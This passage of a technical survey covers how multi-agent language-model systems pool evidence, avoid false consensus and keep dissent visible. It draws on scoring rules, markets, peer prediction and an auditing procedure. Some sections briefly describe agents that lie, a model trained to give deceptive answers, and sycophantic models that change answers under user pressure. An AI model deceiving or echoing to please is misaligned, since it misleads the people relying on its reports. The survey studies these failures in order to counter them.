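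An agent can tell the two cases apart. The liar repeatedly contradicts other scouts about things they can also see, while a private fact in a hidden profile conflicts with no other agent's report, because the others don't have it. Trust should depend on a source's record and on whether its reports conflict with others, not on how many agents make the same claim. Anthropic compares this to courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can discount a liar without dismissing a lone source.

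### Steering the discussion towards unshared facts

A system can also manage the discussion instead of relying on agents to volunteer what they know. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that doesn't answer the question itself. After each message, every agent reports its probabilities, and the controller checks how much the agents disagree, whether the message repeated old information, and whether it added a new fact. The controller then chooses one of four steps: challenge the leading answer, ask for a disagreement to be explained, request an unshared fact, or bring in a quiet agent. The first two go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the last two go to the agent that has spoken least.

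The controller treats early confidence without new evidence as a warning. If the group's average probability for the leading answer is above 0.70 and the last message scored below 0.30 for new evidence, it computes

premature consensus = leading probability × (1 − new evidence).

A group at 0.9 after a message that scored 0.1 gets 0.81, and fixed rules then call for a challenge.

On HiddenBench, a controller with fixed rules averaged 83% accuracy across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. It even scored 13 points higher than agents that had all the facts and no discussion. That comparison favors the controller, which uses far more computation because it can try every possible step before choosing one. The controller's accuracies are also all multiples of 1/45, although the benchmark has 65 tasks, so the comparison figures probably cover a different set of tasks. On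 travel-planning tasks that Babu and colleagues generated themselves, the gain over taking turns was smaller, from 50% to 65%.

Babu and colleagues' controller lost the most accuracy when they removed the step that brings in quiet agents. This suggests a much simpler remedy, in which every agent posts its private facts before the discussion starts, but they didn't compare the controller with it.

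### Scoring each piece of evidence separately

Once the evidence has been pooled, a model usually reads all of it and gives a forecast. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model assess one item at a time. Each call includes only the question and that item. The model labels how strongly the item supports each outcome and names the item's source. A program then converts the labels into likelihoods, keeps one item per source, and combines the likelihoods with a prior using Bayes' rule to calculate the forecast. Because no call includes the other items or the forecast so far, the model can't echo an emerging consensus.

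Chen and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on forecasting and web-research questions. Given the same evidence, LEAP was more accurate than a single reading for all five models, but its Brier score was better for only three. In a more detailed test, they measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Method | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Brier score |
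|---|---|---|
| One reading of all the evidence | 0.184 | 0.269 |
| Linear pooling | 0.112 | 0.239 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.158 | 0.230 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.213 | 0.281 |
| LEAP | 0.088 | 0.206 |

Leaving out the grouping by source nearly doubled the gap, as one would expect if copies of a report were being counted as new evidence. Leaving out the prior widened it even more. LEAP used about twice as many tokens as a single reading because it scored items more than once. A version that scored each item once used almost the same number as a single reading and had a gap of only 0.122.

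The method has two weaknesses. Keeping one item per source discards real evidence when reports from the same source contain separate errors, as Shao and colleagues found with instructions to count each source once. Scoring items separately also can't answer questions like the connector problem, where a model has to see the facts together because neither connector is evidence of anything until someone compares them.

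### What it costs to send evidence

Facts can take fewer tokens to send than probabilities. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, the three sensor readings took 24 tokens and the probability reports about 34. But the 64-entry manual took 460 tokens in plain form, and an agent that has read a large codebase can't send all of it. A compact code fit a 1,024-entry manual into 256 tokens, but Qwen3.5-27B then found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when it could reason for eight times as long. Asking first keeps messages short but needs more calls to the model. In the manual task with a 64-token limit, it used about 12,200 tokens of computation per question, compared with 4,700 for sending what fit.

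Privacy can rule out sending evidence. An agent with access to medical records may be allowed to tell another agent how strongly they support a diagnosis, but not what they contain. Franz Dietrich showed in 2010 that prior and posterior beliefs are enough when the agents' evidence is independent given the truth, so in that case the agents lose nothing by keeping the records private. But a number can still reveal private information. Bob could work out Alice's first bit from her 0.70, and a likelihood ratio can reveal a test result to anyone who knows how accurate the test is. The receiver also can't check a number without seeing the evidence behind it, so it has to rely on the sender's track record and honesty.

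## Can scoring rules and markets make agents report what they believe instead of echoing?

Economists who study surveys, forecasting contests and markets try to design rewards that lead human experts to report honestly, and developers can try the same with AI agents. But some rewards that seem reasonable encourage agents to hide what they know.

Suppose public evidence gives a claim a probability of 0.8. An agent then privately receives a "no" from a source that is right 70% of the time, so its odds fall from 4:1 to 12:7, a probability of 0.63. Its employer asks what the private report said, and will later judge the agent's competence by whether its answer matched the outcome. "Yes" is still more likely to match, so the agent says "yes" and hides its evidence. An employer who understands this learns nothing from the answer. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed this behaviour,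 known as reputational herding, in the 2000s. Honest reporting is the agent's best strategy in this example only if the public probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Unlike an agent in a cascade, whose honest answer doesn't reveal its evidence, this agent misreports its evidence even when asked for it directly.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that forecasters do the opposite in a contest with a single winner. They exaggerate whatever sets them apart, because being slightly better than average wins nothing.

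Rewarding agreement is even worse. If an agent earns a point for giving the majority's answer, and expects the majority to say yes, its best strategy is to say yes whatever it believes. Developers already use such rewards. For example, test-time reinforcement learning trains a model to give the most common answer among its own samples, as Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy explain in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026).

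### When the outcome will be known

If someone will eventually learn whether the claim is true, a proper score makes the agent's real probability its best report. Suppose the agent believes 0.7 and reports r. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²,

which is lowest when r is 0.7. Scoring the plain distance between report and outcome looks just as reasonable, but the expected penalty is then 0.7 − 0.4r, so the agent does best by claiming certainty.

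| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A small bonus for consensus can stop a proper scoring rule from favoring honest reports. Suppose an agent scored by squared error believes an event has probability 0.3, the group's estimate is 0.9, and the agent is also penalized by its squared distance from that estimate. Its best report is then 0.6, which means reporting that the event is likely when it believes the event is unlikely.

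A proper scoring rule rewards an agent for reporting what it believes at the time, but it doesn't make that belief independent of other agents' answers. If the agent has already read those answers and trusts them, its honest report will repeat them.

Language models also have no use for money, so a payment changes a model's reports only if a developer trains the model on it, or uses it to select which models to run or how much weight to give them. Describing a payment in the prompt may change the answers too, but only as any other instruction might. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes a pilot in which models placed pretend bets, with the size of the stake serving as a machine-readable statement of confidence. These bets elicit a model's confidence but give it no incentive to report that confidence honestly.

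### Paying for improvements

Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, from 2003, pays each agent for how much it improves the current estimate. The agents report in turn, and once the outcome is known, each receives

ln(its probability for what happened) − ln(the previous probability for what happened).

Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5 and an agent that believes the probability is 0.7 moves it to 0.7. The agent gains 0.34 if the claim is true and loses 0.51 if it is false, so it expects to gain 0.08. An agent that then repeats 0.7 gets zero. When the payments are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the operator pays at most ln 2, or 0.69, in total, however many agents take part. In practice the rule usually runs as a market, where an automatic market maker sells shares that pay out if the claim is true and raises the price with each purchase.

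An agent that can choose when to report may do better by waiting. Suppose two agents each hold an independent piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time. The first to report expects to gain 0.082 and the second 0.069, because the estimate already includes part of what the second agent's evidence would have shown. Both should therefore report early. Now suppose the agents must estimate whether two coins match. Each sees one coin, and each coin lands heads 51% of the time. The first agent can only move the estimate to 0.51 or 0.49, for an expected gain of about 0.0002. Its report also reveals its coin, which lets the second agent gain nearly all of the remaining 0.69, so each agent should wait for the other. Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner showed in 2016 that, in general, agents hurry when their pieces of evidence are substitutes and delay when the pieces are worth more together.

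*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a market among ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The copies traded for three rounds on each of 50 questions with one right and one wrong answer. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of 5 to 40 copies did no better. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

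This tests the market as a way of pooling answers, but not as an incentive. A fixed formula turned each copy's stated confidence into a bet, and no copy learned from its profits. Accurate traders built up larger budgets over the 50 questions, which is a form of selection, but selecting among copies of one model can't achieve much.

Begin and colleagues also found that direct preference optimization, a common way of training a model to favour the responses that raters preferred, makes models' errors more alike. In the Tulu 3 models, it raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, but additional copies became less useful because their errors were more correlated.

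Bets can also set the weights in a pool. In the scheme that Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) propose in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, each model submits a probability and a wager w, and receives

w × (its score − a baseline from the other models' scores − cw),

where c is a constant. The baseline doesn't depend on the model's own report, so with a proper score, the true probability is the best report whatever the others do. A model that expects to beat the baseline by A should bet A/(2c), and one that expects to fall short should bet nothing. An older version of the scheme lacks the last term, so its best bet is always everything or nothing, which makes a poor weight. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to set each wager from the model's internal state. The resulting pools predicted about as well as ones whose weights came from a central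 system with access to all the models.

### When nobody will check the answer

Many questions, such as whether an essay is well argued, have no outcome to score reports against. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed scoring each agent's report against another agent's report, a method called peer prediction.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds and two agents have independent signals that are each right 70% of the time. An agent with a yes signal should put probability 0.58 on the other agent having one too. If it reports yes, the operator enters a forecast of 0.58 that the other agent will say yes, and gives the agent that forecast's Brier score, where lower is better. If both agents are honest, each expects a score of 0.244. An agent that has a yes signal but reports no gets a forecast of 0.42 instead and expects a score of 0.269, so honesty is its better choice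 as long as the other agent is honest.

But if both agents always say yes, each forecast of 0.58 is scored against a yes, and its squared error is 0.42², or 0.176. Both agents score better than they would by reporting honestly, and neither gains by deviating, so always saying yes is an equilibrium. The operator also has to know the agents' prior to calculate the 0.58.

In 2019, Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck published a fix that pays agents for the mutual information between their reports, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. By the data-processing inequality, an agent cannot raise this quantity by garbling its signal, and an agent that always says yes reduces it to zero. A simple related method uses many questions and pays two agents for how often they agree on the same question, minus how often their answers to different questions match. In the example, honest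 agents earn 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08, while agents that always say yes earn 1 − 1 = 0.

The repair assumes that the agents' reports are correlated only because of what each agent independently observed about the question. If one agent can see the other's answers and copies them, they agree on every question, and the payment rises to 1 − 0.50, or 0.50, more than six times what honest agents earn. Agents can get the same payment without communicating if they both answer from a superficial feature of the question or from a misconception they learned in training. Schemes that reward correlation may therefore reward copying, and much of the correlation among language models does not come from independent observation.

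### Answers that are more common than expected

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) also does without a known outcome, and the operator doesn't need to know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. Respondents earn a second score for predicting the shares accurately.

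In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy turned the idea into a pooling rule that picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% of respondents say yes, but on average they predict that 75% will. The other 35% say no, more than the 25% predicted, so the rule picks no, which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. If 75% and 25% were also the geometric averages of the predictions, the truth serum would give 0.34 points for a no and −0.14 for a yes.

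To see why this can work, suppose respondents know that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% if it weren't. They aren't sure which is true, so their average prediction falls between the two figures. The actual share of yes answers will then be below that average if the true answer is no, and above it if the true answer is yes. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, so they predict many yes answers even though they answer no themselves.

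The rule fails without such people. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) lists the cases: nobody knows the answer, everybody does, those who know can't predict the others' ignorance, or shared errors make a wrong answer more popular than predicted. If the respondents in the Philadelphia survey had predicted only 60% yes, the rule would have picked yes.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the rule on five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, which answered yes-or-no questions and predicted how other language models would answer. The rule gave no consistent improvement. On 100 factual questions from the BoolQ benchmark, it stayed within about two percentage points of a majority vote for every model. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the rule was wrong 80% of the time. The exam's creators had discarded questions that leading models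 could answer, which makes that error rate less surprising. Still, the models had no reliable minority that knew the answer and expected the others to miss it. They predicted each other's votes much better than they predicted whether their own answers were right.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that when agents differ in accuracy but make independent errors, a majority vote favours the right answer by a larger expected margin than the surprisingly popular rule does. Such agents share no popular misconception for the rule to correct. In a simulation of four agents with accuracies from 60% to 90% and two possible answers, the vote was right 85.1% of the time and the rule 79.9%.

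### Training models on each other's answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction as a training signal. A separate expert model estimates how probable one participant's answer is, then estimates it again after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in log probability. In the main experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which had instructions to deceive, and the expert had 135 million parameters. The researchers first trained a model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model.

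An answer's score depends on what the other participants say. When half or more of the four participants were deceptive and the expert was Mistral 7B, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones. An expert with 360 million parameters mostly avoided this. In another test, scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters and at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some questions of that kind. The participants also answered separately. If one could see another's answer, it could make that answer easy to predict by copying it.

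Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train models not to give in to users. For each true-or-false question, the prompt stated a user's opinion, and the model generated 64 responses, each with an answer and a predicted percentage. The serum's scores served as the reward. After training, SmolLM3-3B changed 4% of its 100 test answers when the user gave an opinion, down from 23%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Ordinary training on correct answers did slightly better with about an eightieth of the computation, so the serum makes sense only where correct answers are scarce.

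The result is fragile. No training run was repeated, and the same training hardly changed Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size under the ordinary prompt. On SmolLM3, rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full serum, even though that reward doesn't depend on the answer. The theory doesn't explain this. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model give the same answer to almost every question.

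Another rule, which gives a larger reward for matching a peer on a rarer answer, also reduced the changes, by 15 percentage points. Two versions of a rule without this bonus produced no significant improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the bonus explains the difference, though the rules without it also give a noisier reward.

The serum gives zero reward when all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with certainty. That is better than rewarding unanimity, but it gives a model that has already collapsed onto one answer no incentive to change. The reward also doesn't correct a false belief that the model holds in every response. The pressure in these tests came from a user, and Mytsyk and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model also resisted pressure from other agents.

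## What procedure keeps real disagreement visible in the final answer?

No reward can make two reports independent once one agent has read the other's answer. A group therefore has to collect its agents' views before they talk, and keep a record of them so that a later consensus can't replace them. The procedure below does this, and suits questions where the agents may hold different evidence and nobody can check the answer directly.

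1. Each agent gives a probability before it sees any other agent's answer (a sealed report).
2. Each agent attaches a provenance record of the sources and messages it used.
3. The system corrects each probability using the agent's results on past questions.
4. The system groups the reports that rest on the same evidence root.
5. It pools the groups, counting each root once and the prior once.
6. The agents exchange evidence, but only on the points where they disagree.
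7. Each agent gives a second sealed report.
8. The system outputs the pooled probability, the spread of the reports, the number of separate roots and the strongest dissent.

Researchers have tested several of these steps, but separately and mostly on exam questions where every agent sees the same text. The argument for combining them is therefore partly theoretical.

### Collecting reports before the agents talk

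*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much independence agents lose by communicating. Its 20 agents, which combined four open-weight models with five prompting styles, answered questions from five benchmarks, both alone and in four communication patterns. Even when two agents used different models and prompts and answered alone, whether one was correct had a correlation of 0.35 with whether the other was. The table shows what raised this correlation further.

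| Condition | Added correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain: each agent reads all earlier answers | 0.18 |
| Debate: each agent reads everyone's first answer | 0.12 |
| Tree: answers pass upwards through small groups | 0.07 |
| Hub: one agent reads the others, who don't see each other | 0.01 |
| Both agents use the same model | 0.10 |
| Both agents use the same prompting style | 0.01 |

The figure for sharing a model is uncertain because sharing a model explained almost none of the variation between pairs. Five agents with a correlation of 0.35 are worth about 2.1 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of reports. In a chain, they are worth about 1.6.

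Average accuracy can rise even when many agents abandon correct answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 32% of the agents that were right alone became wrong in a chain, while only 9% of those that were wrong alone became right. Average accuracy still rose slightly because about four-fifths of the agents had been wrong alone.

Each agent has to record its sources when it submits its sealed report, because once it has read the other agents' messages, it may not be able to tell which source convinced it. You can't detect errors that the agents share from training by looking at these records, so the system also needs the agents' past results.

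Those results are also useful for calibration. In Huang and colleagues' groups, the share of agents backing an answer differed from its chance of being right by 18 percentage points on average. Rescaling the shares using questions with known answers cut this to 7 points. But the shares were too low on school mathematics and too high on TruthfulQA, so the questions used for rescaling have to resemble the new ones.

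### Five agents and three sources

Suppose five agents investigate whether a software change caused an outage, starting from a prior probability of 0.5. Three read the same summary of the error logs, and each reports a probability of 0.8. The fourth looks at when customers began to complain and reports 0.7. The fifth installs the change on a test machine, sees no fault and reports 0.2.

Their odds are 4, 4, 4, 7/3 and 1/4. Multiplying all five gives odds of about 37:1, a probability of 0.97. But the first three reports share one root, so the system should count them once:

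4 × 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/3,

which is a probability of 0.70. The log summary and the test cancel each other exactly, which leaves only the evidence from the complaints.

This answer assumes that the summary, the complaints and the test are independent given whether the change caused the outage. It also assumes that the agents are calibrated and that the second and third readings of the summary add nothing to the first. If the three readers had made separate mistakes, their agreement would count for a little more than one report. If the summary's writer had relied on the same complaints, the fourth report would add little and the answer would be closer to 0.5.

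Suppose the fifth agent's test turns out to be faulty because the change was never installed on that machine. Removing the test leaves odds of 28:3, or a probability of 0.90. The system can run the same calculation for every root before anyone finds a fault.

| Evidence removed | Multiplying every report | Counting each root once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| The test | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| The complaints | 0.94 | 0.50 |
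| The log summary | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The test is clearly worth checking when the system counts each root once, but when the system multiplies every report, the test hardly seems to matter and there is little reason to check it.

### Exchanging evidence where the agents disagree

The three agents that read the log summary have little to tell each other. They should exchange evidence with the fifth agent, which ran the test. Another agent may notice that the change is missing from the test machine's settings, but only if the fifth agent sends those settings and not just its estimate of 0.2.

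A few exchanges can be enough. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran debates among eight copies of a model, with each copy reading two randomly chosen others per round. With GPT-4o-mini, two exchanges gave an average accuracy of 77.3% on five benchmarks, while thirteen gave 76.9% and used almost five times as many tokens. The much newer GPT-5.6 Luna also did slightly better with two exchanges on all three benchmarks they tried, although GPT-4.1 lost about five points on school mathematics. More elaborate ways of choosing whom to read had no consistent advantage over random choice. No debate in the study let everyone read everyone, so it supports using few exchanges more strongly than it supports limiting who reads whom. Better evidence for that limit comes from Huang and colleagues' hub, where agents that didn't see each other's answers stayed almost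 as independent as agents working alone.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, had more success with choosing whom each agent reads. They trained one small controller to make that choice and another to adjust how much randomness each model used. With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 72.3% accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a majority vote. It used about a third of the debate's tokens but more than twice the vote's. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 62.6% on mathematics, compared with 49.3% for ordinary debate, but that test didn't include a plain vote. The controllers need training questions with known answers. They also rely on how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, which doesn't show whether two similar arguments share a source.

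The system should remove names from the evidence before passing it on. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed the labels that told an agent which answer was its own and which was a peer's. The agents were copies of one model, so who gave an answer was no reason to trust it more. With the labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19%. Without them, the figures were 51% and 49%.

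Hiding identities made this model abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often, but it also made the model accept a peer's correction 15% less often. Among copies of one model, a right agent meets a wrong peer about as often as a wrong agent meets a right one. Hiding identities therefore helps on balance unless corrections had been more than four times as common as abandoned right answers. In a group of different models, an agent's identity can be evidence of its reliability. The system can use that evidence in the calibration step without showing it to the other agents.

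After the exchange, each agent reports again without seeing the others' new answers. The system must not multiply the odds from these second reports. If all five agents have seen all the evidence and correctly report 0.70, multiplying their odds would give 0.99. The system should instead recalculate the pooled probability from the separate roots, using whatever the agents have learned about each one, and check the result against the second reports. The second reports also show what kind of disagreement remains. The first reports may differ because the agents had different evidence, but agents who still differ after seeing the same evidence interpret it differently.

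### Reporting a dissent or acting on it

Before anyone finds the fault in the test, the final output for the outage might read:

*Probability that the change caused the outage: 0.70. First reports: 0.2 to 0.8. Separate sources: 3. Strongest dissent: a test machine with the change installed showed no fault. Without this test, the probability would be 0.90.*

The strongest dissent here is the root whose removal would most raise the probability of the leading answer. A system that reported only "four agents out of five say yes" would omit this dissent, which is the fact most worth checking.

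A system could go further and sometimes adopt the minority's answer. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions. After two rounds, the agents were split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those. The researchers trained a small statistical classifier to recognise these cases from 22 features of the debate, including whether the minority had kept its position, whether it had introduced new arguments, and how often other agents had endorsed its reasoning.

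The classifier overturned 48 majority answers, 39 of them correctly, which raised overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o judged the same debates, it corrected 70 majority answers but replaced 94 correct ones with wrong ones. Always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy by 19 points.

Even the classifier's reported gain is probably too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same answers they used to report the results. The best single threshold for all the benchmarks, also chosen with hindsight, gave a gain of 1.1 points. The classifier also missed 136 of the 175 cases where the minority was right. Signs that favour a minority are therefore a better reason to have someone check the dissent than to overturn the majority automatically.

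### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, is a similar procedure for people. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and then answer again. In an early study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first estimates differed by a factor of 100 and their last by a factor of about two. Nobody knew the right number, so this convergence was not evidence that the estimates had become more accurate.

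In a 1999 review of trials of the Delphi method, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple pool of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. In an experiment Rowe and Wright published in 1996, people were less likely to change a forecast after reading other people's reasons than after seeing only a statistical summary. When they did change it after reading reasons, the new forecast tended to be better. This supports exchanging evidence instead of numbers, though copies of one model mostly lack the differences in knowledge that human experts bring to a panel.

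### Auditing a consensus

An auditor can start by comparing each agent's sealed report with its final one. Suppose the fifth agent in the outage case raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.8. If its record shows that it learned the change was missing from the test machine, the increase is justified. If it received only the other agents' probabilities, the auditor should ask why it gave up its own evidence.

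Another test is whether an agent would have voted the same way without its neighbours' messages. Lin and colleagues describe treating votes that fail this test as derivative and giving them less weight. If there are sealed reports, the auditor can compare them with the votes without running the agents again. Otherwise, the auditor has to rerun each agent several times with the messages removed, because models often change their answers just from reconsidering alone, as Hao and colleagues found.

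Huang and colleagues built a similar comparison into a trained system that estimates whether a group's answer is right. The full system scored a right answer above a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the share of votes. Most of the improvement came from other information, including who had talked to whom and how the agents' errors were correlated. Adding the run without communication to a version that already had this information raised the figure only from 81.3% to 81.9%.

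An auditor should also check how often unanimous answers are right. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers from Qwen3-8B to each question in a medical exam. All eight agreed from the start on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), four models answered legal questions twelve times each. When all twelve of a model's answers to a question matched, they were right 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. The model whose answers matched most often had the lowest accuracy in these cases.

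Panels of different models can be unanimously wrong much less often. The four models in *LLMs as a Jury* were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions (3%) and on none of 530 mathematics problems, while Qwen3-8B was unanimously wrong on about 8% of all the medical questions. In one of the six cases, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. But models from different companies can be confidently wrong together. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance.

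Error rates among unanimous answers vary too much for a developer to use one from another study, so someone has to check a random sample of the system's own unanimous answers. Even if none of 100 sampled answers is wrong, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

### When to stop, abstain or ask a person

In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) tested a rule that uses agreement to decide when to stop a debate. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the agents agree. The system divides the probability of that score when the group is right by its probability when the group is wrong, then multiplies the ratios from all rounds so far. If the product reaches 19:1, the system accepts the answer. If it falls to 1:19, the system stops without a consensus, and the developer can send the question to a person or a stronger model.

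The agents were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On school mathematics, the judge's agreement score averaged 0.85 when the group was right and 0.38 when it was wrong, and debates almost always stopped after one round. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the score averaged 0.93 when the group was right and 0.95 when it was wrong, so it did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and almost every debate ran to the limit of eight rounds. Morandi fitted these averages on 40 questions per benchmark. A developer can run the same check before relying on agreement, but needs more than 40 questions when the models are nearly always right, because the sample will contain few wrong answers.

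The rule also counts every round as new evidence, although agents who keep agreeing may only be repeating themselves. In Morandi's simulations, the rule's error rates rose from under 2% to about 7% when successive scores had a correlation of 0.6. It is better to stop when the latest exchange has neither produced a new root nor changed any agent's interpretation of an old one.

Whether the system should act on its answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer means a loss of 10, and asking a person, who can settle the question, means a loss of 2. Asking is then better when the probability that the answer is right is below 0.8. In the outage case, acting at 0.70 has an expected loss of 3, so the system should ask. If someone has already shown that the test was faulty, the probability is 0.90 and the expected loss is 1, so the system can act. A system that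 multiplied all five reports would put the expected loss at about 0.3 from the start and would never ask.

It also makes sense to refer the question to a person when the answer depends on a single root that nobody has checked. In the outage case, removing the log summary lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.37, which reverses the conclusion. If no person is available, the system should abstain and report the disagreement.

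Wang, Wang and Yang built a method that can abstain even when all eight sampled answers agree. It scores the consensus on whether the reasons behind the answers support each other and on how many of the eight samples keep their answer after reading retrieved evidence against it. A right consensus scored higher than a wrong one about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The system answered 55% of the unanimous medical questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. If it had answered all of them, it would have got 13.4% wrong, which on average meets the error limit of 15%. It abstained on the other 45% because it had too few checked questions to establish this with confidence. With more checked questions from the same field, it answered about nine in ten.

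### When the procedure isn't worth it

Five agents that each report twice need at least ten model calls, plus the work of exchanging reports and grouping sources. Extra rounds also take time. In Morandi's test, a single vote among the three models took 12 seconds per MMLU question and was right 94.4% of the time, while five rounds of debate took 52 seconds and were right 93.8%. On school mathematics, both methods were right 99.0% of the time.

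Forcing agents to disagree can also add noise. In the test with retrieved counter-evidence, Wang and colleagues told the samples to play devil's advocate. Between 14.0% and 26.5% of wrong consensuses flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. But right consensuses are much more common, so even at the most favourable of these rates, about 21 right answers would flip along with 26 wrong ones among the 746 unanimous medical answers. Some of the wrong ones would only change to another wrong answer. A reviewer can use a forced objection to decide where to look, but it shouldn't count as a dissenting report, because no agent found evidence for it.

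A single strong agent may also match or outperform the group, as Manrique and colleagues found on Colombian law. When every agent reads the same text and one model has clearly been the most accurate on past questions, a developer should usually use that model alone.

The procedure helps most when the agents hold different evidence and a mistake would be serious. Even then, a developer doesn't have to run all of it every time. Sealed reports and grouping by source add little to the cost of agents that would have run anyway. The developer can reserve the exchange for cases where the reports diverge or most of them rest on one source.
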